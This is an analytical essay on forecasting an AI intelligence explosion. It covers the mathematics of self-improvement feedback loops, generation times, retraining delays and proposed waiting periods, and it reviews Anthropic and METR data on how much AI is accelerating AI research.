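Assuming a fixed supply of chips always makes the forecast slower than it should be if the supply is actually growing, and this error is largest where experiments matter most. Leaving experiments out of the model always makes the forecast faster. The usual software model does both and gives a forecast of 3.8 years.

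If the supply of chips grows 3.3-fold a year, the two mistakes roughly cancel, since the other rows then give between 2.9 and 4.6 years. If power, factories or money hold growth to 1.5-fold, the same rows give 5 to 10 years and the usual model is too fast. It is far too fast if the supply stops growing. If cheaper experiments make up for the shortage, as Forethought expects, the first row is closer to the truth and the usual model is too slow.

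Even the last two columns are partly static, because in them the supply of chips grows at a constant rate however good AI becomes. That growth can make a singularity arrive sooner, but it can't create one where the feedback loop is too weak. To create one there, the supply of chips has to respond to AI, as it does in the model of Davidson, Halperin and colleagues.

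## How long each round of improvement takes

The growth equation assumes that research speeds up as soon as AI improves. In practice, a better algorithm helps with research only after somebody has tested it, trained a model with it and put that model to work. The time each round of improvement takes is called the generation time, a term borrowed from subjects such as population growth. The equation leaves it out, so any model built on the equation sets it to zero.

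### Solomonoff's four years

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* retells a 1985 example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which each round of improvement is shorter than the last. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI running on those computers takes over the research that keeps the trend going. The first doubling takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year. Each doubling after that takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into four years.

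Hans Moravec later found that the gains don't have to be exponential to produce a singularity. If the machines of generation n run n² times as fast as the first ones, the rounds last 2 years, 6 months, 2.7 months and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into about 3.3 years. If the machines run only n times as fast, the rounds still get shorter, but their total length has no limit, so there is no singularity. The first 83 generations take ten years, and the next ten years bring about 12,300 more. Speed would have to grow only slightly faster than in this linear case to produce a singularity.

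Solomonoff's example leaves out the growing amounts of labour and capital that faster chips have required. It also requires new chips sooner than any factory could make them. The eleventh doubling would have to take 17 hours, including the manufacture of the chips.

### Rounds of fixed length

Steps in AI research can last months, so a smooth equation for its progress can be badly wrong. The sound also grows in steps when a microphone picks up its own speaker, because each round has to travel through the air. But at a distance of 30 metres, a step lasts about a tenth of a second, which is short enough for a smooth equation to work for most purposes.

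Let A_n be the level of AI after n rounds, and let each round add an amount f(A_n) that depends on that level:

A_{n+1} = A_n + f(A_n)

Self-improvement can't produce a singularity if every round takes the same time, however steeply f rises. With three-month rounds, only 16 fit into four years, and each adds a finite amount. The same is true if the rounds get shorter but never fall below some minimum, even one minute.

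The table applies this to the curve with p = 1.5 that reaches infinity after four years. In the last two columns, research keeps the speed it had at the start of a round until the round ends.

| Years from start | Instant feedback | Three-month rounds | One-year rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 16 | 8.5 | 4.3 |
| 4 | infinite | 40 | 8.8 |
| 5 | – | 1,300 | 22 |
| 6 | – | 610 million | 72 |

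Even one-year rounds eventually far exceed an exponential with the same starting speed. The exponential reaches only 20 after six years and 148 after ten, by which time one-year rounds have reached 25 million.

The smooth equation is reasonably accurate as long as each doubling takes much longer than a round of improvement. By year three in this example, the instant-feedback curve is doubling about every four months and is already at nearly twice the level reached with three-month rounds. The curve's fastest growth comes after that point, so a forecaster who quotes the blow-up date is relying on the part of the model that fits worst.

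### The two conditions for a singularity

A singularity therefore requires rounds that shrink towards zero, and they have to shrink quickly enough. If T_n is the length of round n and ΔA_n is the gain it brings, A becomes infinite at a finite date exactly when

ΣT_n converges and ΣΔA_n diverges

The condition on T_n, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the Zeno condition, means that infinitely many rounds take a finite total time. The condition on ΔA_n, called boundlessness, means that the gains add up to more than any finite level. Solomonoff's example meets both. Boundlessness is easy to meet, since the gains may even shrink from round to round, as long as they don't shrink too fast. But if the rounds don't shorten fast enough to meet the Zeno condition, larger gains can't make up for it.

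The paper gives two extreme cases. In one loop, round n takes 1/n as long as the first round, and each round multiplies A by 2^A. In the other, round n takes 1/n^1.01 as long as the first and adds only 1/n to A. Only the second loop has a singularity, because the round times in the first shrink slightly too slowly to add up to a finite total.

This is mathematically correct, but it would be a poor guide to which loop is more worrying. Suppose that A starts at 1 and the first round takes a year. After a little over two years, A has reached a 620-digit number in the loop without a singularity and about 3 in the other. The second loop reaches its singularity after roughly a century.

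In the smooth equation with a constant p, anything that grows faster than every exponential also reaches infinity at a finite date. Once rounds take time, AI usually grows faster than every exponential but stays finite. The paper concludes that rising growth rates do not by themselves show that a singularity is coming. If AI grew by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after, and the pattern continued, it would improve about 310-fold in a year but never become infinite. AI's doubling time would keep falling, but the generation time need not fall, because each round could contain more doublings.

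### The effect of a three-month delay

Li and colleagues reach a similar result with a smooth equation. They assume that the difficulty of finding new ideas depends on the level of AI now, while research labour depends on the level a fixed time D earlier, because new models take time to deploy:

dA/dt = cA(t)^(1−β) × [kA(t−D)]^λ

Here c and k are constants. Without the delay, this is the equation for the software loop. With any fixed delay, however short, A stays finite at every date, whatever the value of r. If r is above 1, the logarithm of A eventually grows exponentially, and its doubling time is

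D × ln 2 / ln r

For illustration, Li and colleagues use Chan and colleagues' values of λ and β, which make r about 1.39. The model then reaches infinity after 16.7 months if there is no delay. With a three-month delay, it never reaches infinity, and the logarithm of A doubles about every 6.4 months.

If the logarithm of an improvement doubles every 6.4 months, the improvement itself is squared in that time. A tenfold improvement would become a hundredfold one after 6.4 months, a 10,000-fold one after 13 months and a 100-million-fold one after 19 months.

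The formula describes the model's long-run behavior, which takes a while to appear. If AI has been at a constant level for the three months before the start, the model with the delay gives a tenfold improvement at 16.7 months, when the model without it gives an infinite one. The model with the delay takes about 21 months to overtake steady progress with a doubling every 4.5 months. After three years, AI has improved roughly 5,000-fold in this model, compared with 256-fold under steady progress. Leaving out the delay therefore makes the forecast much too early, but a lack of visible acceleration in the first year and a half would not show that the loop was weak.

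The proof applies only when all of AI's help arrives after the delay, and Li and colleagues say that it doesn't cover a system in which some help is instant. In reality, all help takes some time, so a singularity would still be impossible. But if some much quicker form of help were strong enough to sustain growth by itself, three months would be the wrong delay for the formula.

Progress could also be dangerously fast without any acceleration. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* considers a world in which AI makes research ten times as fast. Progress follows the same trend as before, but a decade's worth happens each year.

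### What sets the length today

The many ways AI can improve AI take very different amounts of time. An AI can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds. A better method for pretraining takes months to develop and use, and a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. The fastest kinds of improvement probably run out quickly if the model itself stays the same, so the slower ones are likely to matter more.

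Suppose a round of improvement takes six months, with two months of research and experiments, three of training and one of testing and deployment. If AI makes the research ten times as fast, the round still takes 4.2 months. To shorten it much further, a company has to speed up training and testing too. But training requires a certain number of steps in sequence, and some experiments and tests have to run for a minimum time.

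Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, works out how tightly this limits the feedback. Burtsev's ratio R compares the help that an improvement gives to later research with the rate at which further progress gets harder. A small extra improvement grows from round to round if R is above 1. But if the full cycle takes a time τ, the growth rate of that extra improvement can't exceed

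ln R / τ

no matter how many researchers and chips a company adds. With R = 2 and a half-year cycle, a small lead can at most double every six months. A three-month cycle would allow it to double every three. The expression has the same form as the long-run rate that Li and colleagues found, which is some reassurance that the limit doesn't come from one particular way of writing the equation. The half-year cycle in Burtsev's simulations is an assumption, though a plausible one.

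AI will probably shorten each round of improvement, so a forecaster who assumes rounds will always take as long as they do today is also doing static analysis. Assuming that rounds will keep shrinking by the same percentage is the opposite mistake. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* sketches a path between the two. At first, AI improves exponentially at a human pace. Then automation shortens the rounds, and growth accelerates. As rounds near their minimum length, growth settles into a much faster exponential, and it later levels off as AI approaches some ceiling. Anyone who fitted a curve during the acceleration could easily mistake it for the approach to a singularity.

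The paper suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning. This would help forecasters a great deal, since it is hard to tell from a chart of benchmark scores whether those times are shrinking.

### Training a new model each time

The most obvious delay is training. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated that a leading training run takes about three months and that new frontier models come one to two years apart. It concluded that retraining would slow an intelligence explosion but would not stop progress from accelerating.

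A company has to double the speed of both research and training to double the overall pace. Forethought very roughly estimates that software efficiency must double five times before research runs twice as fast. A sixth doubling can then halve the training time. Companies normally use better algorithms to train a more capable model with the same amount of computation, but they could instead train an equally capable model with half the computation, which takes half as long on the same chips. The pace then doubles after every six doublings of efficiency instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20 percent longer.

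Retraining delays acceleration proportionally more when the feedback loop is stronger. With Chan and colleagues' values for λ and β, the pace of research would double after about 2.6 doublings of efficiency, and one more doubling for training would make this take 39 percent longer. If the pace of research doubled with every doubling of efficiency, retraining would make the acceleration take twice as long.

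This assumes that training time falls along with everything else. Forethought also modelled a sudden start, in which AI takes over all the research while training runs are still long. The table shows how many months the model takes to reach infinity.

| Efficiency doublings needed to double the pace of research | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
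| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

With 100-day runs, the explosion takes more than three times as long as it would without retraining. Waiting may not explain all of this, because in the model with retraining, half of the computing power also goes to training, which leaves only half for research. Whether the slowdown is closer to 20 percent or a factor of three depends mostly on whether companies shorten their training runs before AI takes over the research. If automation comes gradually, they have time and good reason to do so.

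Neither calculation includes a minimum length for a round, so the models can still reach infinity. If training always took at least two weeks, for example, the figures in the table would be too low for the final stretch, although AI might already have improved enormously by then.

A company can also avoid much of the retraining. Better prompts, better tools and more efficient ways of running a model can improve an existing AI immediately, and further training can improve it without a new pretraining run. Forethought thinks these methods could allow a very fast explosion, though its models leave them out. The figures Kaplan published show large gains after pretraining, which gives this view some support. But further training still takes time, and nobody knows how much a company could improve a model this way before it needed a new base model.

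Training data may add another delay. Developers now get it from human writing, human experts and human-built software. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that AI above the human level would have to produce better data than any that exists, which would slow the loop but not stop it. Reinforcement learning can already produce data of better than human quality, so this seems right at least for tasks with answers that a computer can check, though it is less clear for work that can't be scored reliably.

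### Deliberate delays

People can also make each round longer on purpose. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a legal "waiting period", initially 60 to 90 days, before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve future models. Anthropic, which Dario Amodei runs, is experimenting with a 14-day wait. It also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the explanation that Anthropic wanted better alignment and security for the model's weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision.

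Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports the AI Futures Project's median estimates of what waiting periods would do if they lasted throughout the acceleration.

| Waiting period | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

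The estimates for the longer wait generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model. All of these estimates are very uncertain.

By contrast, the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Research continues during the delay, so the later training run can presumably start with better algorithms. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both descriptions can be accurate, since a delay can erase much of a company's lead while barely changing when the technology arrives.

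A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies in every round. It also matters more as progress speeds up, since a two-week-old model falls further behind the newest one. Li and colleagues' formula gives a rough estimate of the long-run effect. If the loop already has a three-month delay, adding 14 days raises the doubling time of the logarithm from 6.4 to 7.4 months, and adding 90 days raises it to almost 13 months.

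An alternative is to limit how much computing power companies use to make AI more capable. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. The AI Futures Project expects a much smaller effect from a 90-day wait. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) consider caps about as good as such waits, or slightly better overall. They would ideally use both, because a cap slows progress immediately while a wait has more lasting benefits.

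The mathematics supports part of that argument. In the version of the software loop without a delay, Li and colleagues show that diverting a constant share of AI labour away from capabilities research postpones the singularity but doesn't prevent it. With their illustrative values, diverting half would postpone it from 16.7 months to about 44. To keep growth exponential instead, the diverted share would have to keep rising, to 47 percent when AI is ten times as capable as at the start and 85 percent when it is a thousand times as capable.

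Forecasts that leave out such decisions may miss a feedback that works against acceleration. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) gave the speed of recent progress as a reason to slow down. If faster progress makes companies and governments more cautious, their caution lengthens the next round. The growth equation has no term for this, just as von Foerster's equation had no term for parents choosing to have fewer children.

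The response may still be weak, because a company that waits alone can lose its lead. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Improvements also spread between companies. Burtsev shows that a group of companies can sustain an acceleration even if none of them could do so alone, so one company's wait lengthens only some of the loops. Lifland thinks that many years of slowdown are necessary and probably require an agreement with China, while Amodei considers a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable. Forecasters have little basis for assuming that the 14-day wait will stay the same, since it could end with the experiment or a law could replace it with a much longer one.

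## What AI companies' own data show about the feedback

Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures on their own use of AI, and in late 2026 METR examined Anthropic's internal records. Such data could show whether the feedback loop is already operating. But a company can have AI do most of its coding without getting much more research done. Even if research speeds up a lot, the loop may be too weak to keep progress accelerating by itself.

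### How much of the work AI does

The table gives the main published figures, as reported by Chan and colleagues and Cunningham and colleagues.

| Company | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI's share of approved code | from a few percent to over 80%, January 2025 to May 2026 |
| Anthropic | R&D work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision | from 1% to 26%, March to August 2026 |
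| Anthropic | Lines of code merged per engineer per day | about 8-fold, 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 |
| OpenAI | Share of research computing that runs coding models for staff | 100-fold, in the six months to July 2026 |

OpenAI's increase sounds the most dramatic, but the share must have started at 1 percent or less, since it can't exceed 100 percent. It could have risen from 0.01 percent to 1 percent or from 0.5 percent to 50 percent, which would mean very different things. OpenAI also says that practically all parts of the company use AI, which gives even less idea of how much AI contributes.

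Anthropic's 26 percent is closer to the right input for a model of automation, because it counts work that AI finishes and not just code that it writes. That share rose very fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. But companies presumably hand over the easiest work first, so the remaining 74 percent may take longer to automate.

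There is some evidence about judgement, which is the harder part. In an Anthropic test of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 percent for the Claude models of 2025. But Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

### How much more research gets done

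Kwa, a METR researcher, discusses why Anthropic's figure of eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much research, though not all of Kwa's colleagues agree. By Amdahl's law, if coding is half of every project, even instant coding would only double the number of finished projects. Most of an eightfold increase in code would then be code that people previously wouldn't have bothered to write.

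A randomised trial is the best way to measure AI's effect on output. METR ran one in early 2025 with 16 experienced developers, who worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly allowed or prohibited the use of AI. The tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, although the developers thought afterwards that it had made them about 20 percent faster.

That result is now out of date. In newer data from METR (2026), developers from the original trial took about 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits took about 4 percent less, though neither result was statistically significant. Many developers also avoided submitting tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which made the trial hard to run and probably made AI look less useful than it is.

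The trial is still a good reason to distrust surveys. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and an Anthropic survey in which staff put the figure at about 4. People may feel faster because they use AI for extra tasks of little value. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey, it found that the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. *My picture of the present in AI*, written before Anthropic announced Mythos, gives an outside estimate that is lower than the staff's, with a speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic of about 1.6 times, up from 1.4 at the start of 2026.

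### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment avoids some of these problems by starting from how fast the models improved. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a small METR team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, working the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time jobs. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic but got free use of its models.

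METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Most of the public evidence for this is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on that index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

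The interval understates the uncertainty, because other reasonable ways of analysing the same scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. If the earlier scores were too low, some of the apparent acceleration isn't real.

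Forecasters mostly hadn't expected the pace to double so soon. In August 2025, experts surveyed by METR gave a median 20 percent chance that effective computing power would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8 percent. Mowshowitz reports that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. A doubling is less than the tripling in the survey, but it came more than two years before the survey's deadline.

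METR tentatively guesses that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, for example, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, though factors other than AI probably mattered more in late 2025.

However, training runs use only part of a company's chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments as well. Tadepalli uses a model in which

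software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

If labour and chips both double, progress becomes twice as fast. Doubling the labour alone would make it 1.46 times as fast, and doubling the chips alone 1.37 times. After accounting for the extra chips, Tadepalli estimates that AI's share of the acceleration is below 50 percent.

The two estimates partly measure different things. Tadepalli's holds computing power fixed, so it counts only the extra labour that AI provides. But if Anthropic bought or reassigned chips because AI had made experiments more worthwhile, the extra chips are also an effect of AI, and a dynamic analysis should include them. Tadepalli's figure is the better guide to what would happen if a government capped computing power for research. Without a cap, METR's may be the better guide, provided the company can keep finding more chips.

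### What Anthropic redacted

Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which kinds of evidence were missing. It also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it, so the private evidence shouldn't be treated as proof.

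METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The redactions matter most for this finding, because it bears directly on whether the feedback loop can continue and Anthropic redacted the analysis of the individual bottlenecks.

Anthropic's public statements were more cautious than its private ones. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company said in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same document, Anthropic said it was plausible that the overall speed-up exceeded 2, although it thought its central estimate, just under 2, was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

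The number 2 is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. The company meets it by observing or expecting progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, if the increase plausibly comes from AI and not from computing power or other inputs (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Cotra, who works at METR but didn't see the unredacted report, thinks Anthropic has crossed this threshold. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), considers it plausible that the company's models from July already had. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of what it expects from future models. However, meeting the threshold doesn't establish whether the loop can sustain itself.

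### The 15 percent threshold

Cunningham and colleagues estimated how strong the loop would have to be. They multiply three quantities, and progress keeps accelerating without any growth in outside inputs if

r × u × 6.5 > 1

- r is the returns to research effort, which they set at 1.
- u is how much more research gets done, as a proportion, when AI gains one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
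- 6.5 is the number of points that AI gains when algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient. A doubling of efficiency is therefore worth about 4.5 points.

If r is 1, u has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. If algorithms become twice as efficient and the model gains 4.5 points, a 15 percent gain per point nearly doubles research effort. With r at 1, that eventually almost doubles efficiency again. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

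Nobody has measured u directly. Cunningham and colleagues use Claude 3.7 Sonnet as their starting point. It was released in February 2025 together with Anthropic's coding agent, when studies didn't clearly show that AI helped engineers. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If research is now four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff reported, productivity has grown by an average of about 9 percent per point, since 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. At 15 percent per point, research would have become more than nine times as productive.

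The table repeats the calculation for other speed-ups. The last column gives the pace their model eventually settles at if staff and other outside inputs keep growing as before. It leaves out any extra contribution from larger training runs.

| Total speed-up of research over 16 points | Gain per point | Strength of the loop (threshold is 1) | Eventual pace compared with no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
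| 1.4 times | 2% | 0.14 | 1.2 times |
| 2 times | 4% | 0.28 | 1.4 times |
| 4 times | 9% | 0.56 | 2.3 times |
| 8 times | 14% | 0.84 | 6.4 times |

A feedback loop can therefore more than double the pace of progress while staying well below the threshold. In that case the pace would level off, and it would fall again if companies stopped adding staff and chips.

The 9 percent is probably too high as an average, because staff likely overestimated the factor of 4. That factor also comes from a document about Mythos Preview, while the 16 points measure progress up to a different model. The factor of 4 describes people's work, and research also needs computing power. If labour has a weight of 0.55, as Tadepalli uses, a fourfold increase in labour raises research output only 2.1-fold, or about 5 percent per point.

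But the latest gain may be larger than the average. If the gain per point started near zero and rose steadily over the 16 points, an average of 9 percent would mean the latest point was worth about 18 percent, which is over the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain has been rising. They compare the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, which hardly helped researchers, with the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5, which helped them a lot.

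The threshold is also uncertain. The required gain would fall to about 8 percent if r were 1.9, the central estimate for language models that Ho and Whitfill got by counting papers, and rise to about 22 percent if r were 0.7. The figure of 6.5 assumes that better algorithms improve a model as much as an equivalent increase in training compute, which may be wrong if some algorithms only help in very large training runs.

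### Whether METR's finding changes the estimate

METR's assessment, published about seven weeks after the calculation, gives a rough check that doesn't depend on how productive people feel. If AI has raised the pace to about 1.8 times what it was, and the pace has already settled, the strength of the loop is 1 − 1/1.8, or 0.44. That corresponds to a gain of about 7 percent per point, fairly close to the 9 percent from the staff survey.

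This estimate is too low if the pace is still rising. It is also too low if AI was already helping before October 2025, because the comparison then leaves out part of AI's effect. It is too high if Tadepalli is right about the chips and the company can't keep adding them. METR's finding makes a substantial feedback loop more credible, but it doesn't show that the loop has passed the threshold. Chan and colleagues also judge that the gains haven't reached the threshold yet, though they think newer systems are probably getting close.

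The finding is about well-specified tasks, where a computer can usually check the answer. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish these narrow abilities from the broad ones that matter for most of the economy. The feedback loop in narrow abilities could sustain itself even though a forecast based on it would predict far too fast economic growth.

### One-off and self-sustaining speed-ups

A company might double its pace once and then stay at the new pace. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt and show how it could happen even if AI is doing the work. Suppose training depends on two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process 100 times as efficient cuts the total computing power needed by a little under half. Efficiency almost doubles, and further improvements to the same process add practically nothing.

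The acceleration may also have had causes other than AI assistance. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic is seeing the same one-off improvement from reasoning training that OpenAI had in 2024. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's graph and finds that the scores also fit a jump when Mythos arrived, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. dprkay suspects that some of the unreleased models on the graph are different versions of released ones, in which case the graph has fewer independent results than it appears to. Mowshowitz agrees that the released models alone could suggest a single jump, but thinks the unreleased ones rule that out.

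The subtitle of Cotra's post describes the opposite case: *if* acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. We may not be able to tell from the next few months of scores whether acceleration is compounding. For example, if the index now rises by 28 points a year, it could continue at that rate, or the rate could double every year.

| Months from now | Points gained at a steady pace | Points gained if the pace doubles yearly |
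|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 7.6 |
| 6 | 14 | 16.7 |
| 9 | 21 | 27.5 |
| 12 | 28 | 40.4 |

Epoch AI's 90 percent range for the next record-setting model in November was almost 10 points wide. The difference of 2.7 points after six months would be too small to distinguish from that noise, but the difference after a year would be fairly clear.

The same problem comes up if an observer counts improvements instead of reading scores. Suppose progress is accelerating, and each doubling of efficiency takes on average 76 percent as long as the one before, as in Chan and colleagues' example. If the waiting times vary as randomly as the gaps between radioactive decays, an observer needs to see about nine doublings before the shortening trend is twice as large as its standard error. Those nine doublings take 17 months on average, and by then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

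An observer can detect acceleration sooner by recording smaller steps. If the observer can see every 10 percent gain in efficiency, and the waiting times are just as random, about 33 improvements are enough. These take about 13 months, and the pace has then risen only 3.5-fold, but that is still late for anyone who wants to respond early. A weak acceleration could stay hidden for a very long time. If each doubling takes 95 percent as long as the last, the observer needs to see about 27 doublings. These calculations also assume that nothing else changes, but a new training method or a large purchase of chips could produce a run of quick improvements by itself.

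### Data that would tell them apart

Companies could get an answer sooner by measuring the parts of the feedback loop separately. Cunningham et al. and Chan et al. both list data that companies could report. The table shows how some of these data would differ between the two kinds of speed-up.

| Data | One-off speed-up | Self-sustaining acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Extra research output from each new index point | stays below the threshold | rises above it and stays there |
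| Growth in algorithmic efficiency, after allowing for added staff and chips | rises once and levels off | keeps rising |
| AI's share of technical advances | stalls at the harder kinds | spreads to the harder kinds |
| Types of algorithm that improve | mainly those that are quick to test | all those that limit progress |

To allow for staff and chips, outsiders need to know how each company divides its research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. They also need the training compute of models released since 2024, which companies mostly keep secret. Total staff numbers aren't enough, because many employees don't do research. Chan and colleagues note that existing reporting rules either don't properly cover AI research inside companies or don't specify which numbers to report.

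Much of this is the kind of information that Anthropic redacted. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report it to governments and outside auditors, which wouldn't require giving it to competitors.

The most direct test would be a new randomised trial. METR's developer trial compared people who used AI with people who didn't, but the loop depends on how much a better model adds. A company could give randomly chosen research teams its newest model while others kept the previous one, the kind of comparison Cunningham and colleagues ask for. If the two models were five points apart, the teams with the newer one would have to get about twice as much research done to reach the threshold of 15 percent per point. An average gain of 9 percent per point would make them about 1.5 times as productive. Those two results should be much easier to tell apart than a 9 percent gain and a 15 percent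 gain, though the teams would need enough time to learn to use the new model and enough computing power to test what it produced.
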